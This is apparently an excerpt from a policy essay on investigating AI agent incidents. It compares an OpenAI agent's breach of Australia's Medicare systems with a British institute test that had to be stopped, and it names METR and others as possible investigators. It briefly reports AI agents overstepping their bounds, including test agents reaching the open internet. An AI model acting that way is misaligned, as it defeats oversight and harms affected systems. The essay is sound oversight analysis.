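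Although Anthropic had an interest in blaming the test and the institute had an interest in blaming the model, each criticised its own side, which is decent evidence of good faith. It is weaker evidence that they found every fault, because both could have missed one that neither wanted to look for. According to Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether this and similar incidents were publicity stunts for powerful models. That seems far-fetched for a government institute that had to stop its own tests, but an outside investigator could have answered the suspicion better than either party.

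### What was missing in each case

| Function | Medicare breach | British test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Receive the report | Services Australia, through a public inbox, once OpenAI chose to write | The institute found the incident itself and told the NCSC and GitHub |
| Investigate | Services Australia and PM&C on the government's side, OpenAI on the agent's | The institute and Anthropic, separately |
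| Order a remedy | Departments had to review their own systems, but no AI regulator could give OpenAI orders | The institute changed its own tests but could not order Anthropic to change the model |

Australia relied on OpenAI's goodwill for the report of the breach and for most of what it knows about the agent. It had no AI regulator that could make OpenAI test its agents differently. Requiring companies to report breaches would solve only part of this, because even if OpenAI had written on the day it found the breach, the Australian government would still have needed access to the logs to check the company's account.

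Britain depended on Anthropic and OpenAI for any correction of the models, but not for the report, because the test ran on the institute's own systems and its staff could read the transcripts. It lacked an investigator other than the two parties. In August the institute said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review and was still working out the scope. No result appears to have come out by early December.

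### Who should investigate the testers

The institute's staff have to handle the first hours of any such incident because only they can stop the runs and preserve the machines. They also understand the test best. But they chose the settings, and the institute's access to future models depends on companies' confidence in it, so staff may describe a design error as an industry norm.

METR is the obvious outside candidate because it has done similar work, though on varying terms. It took no payment from OpenAI but had only six days there. Anthropic agreed to much better terms for a group of other incidents, in which a misconfiguration had let its own test agents reach the open internet. METR would have eight weeks and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information. However, METR can extend the work only if Anthropic agrees. METR also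 evaluates models and belongs to the same small profession as the institute, so its staff may share the institute's assumptions about what a normal test looks like.

One critic of OpenAI's terms wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, with a law to compel companies after severe incidents. The same demand makes sense for a public testing body, which has no product to protect and so should find the demand easier to accept than a company would.

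Other British bodies are less suitable. The NCSC helped redesign the institute's security, so it would be judging its own advice. Ollie Ilott, the senior official in the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, used to direct the institute. A foreign institute would have the skills and be more independent, but it might go easy on a partner that could later investigate it.

METR is probably still the best choice for the July incident, if the British government publishes its terms. The investigators should get the transcripts of all 122 runs, not just the ten in which the institute found a problem, and should be free to publish without the institute's approval, except for details that would help an attacker. For later incidents, the government should choose the investigator in advance. The plan for Britain's new capability to respond to AI agent incidents should name who takes over if the institute's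 own test causes an incident.
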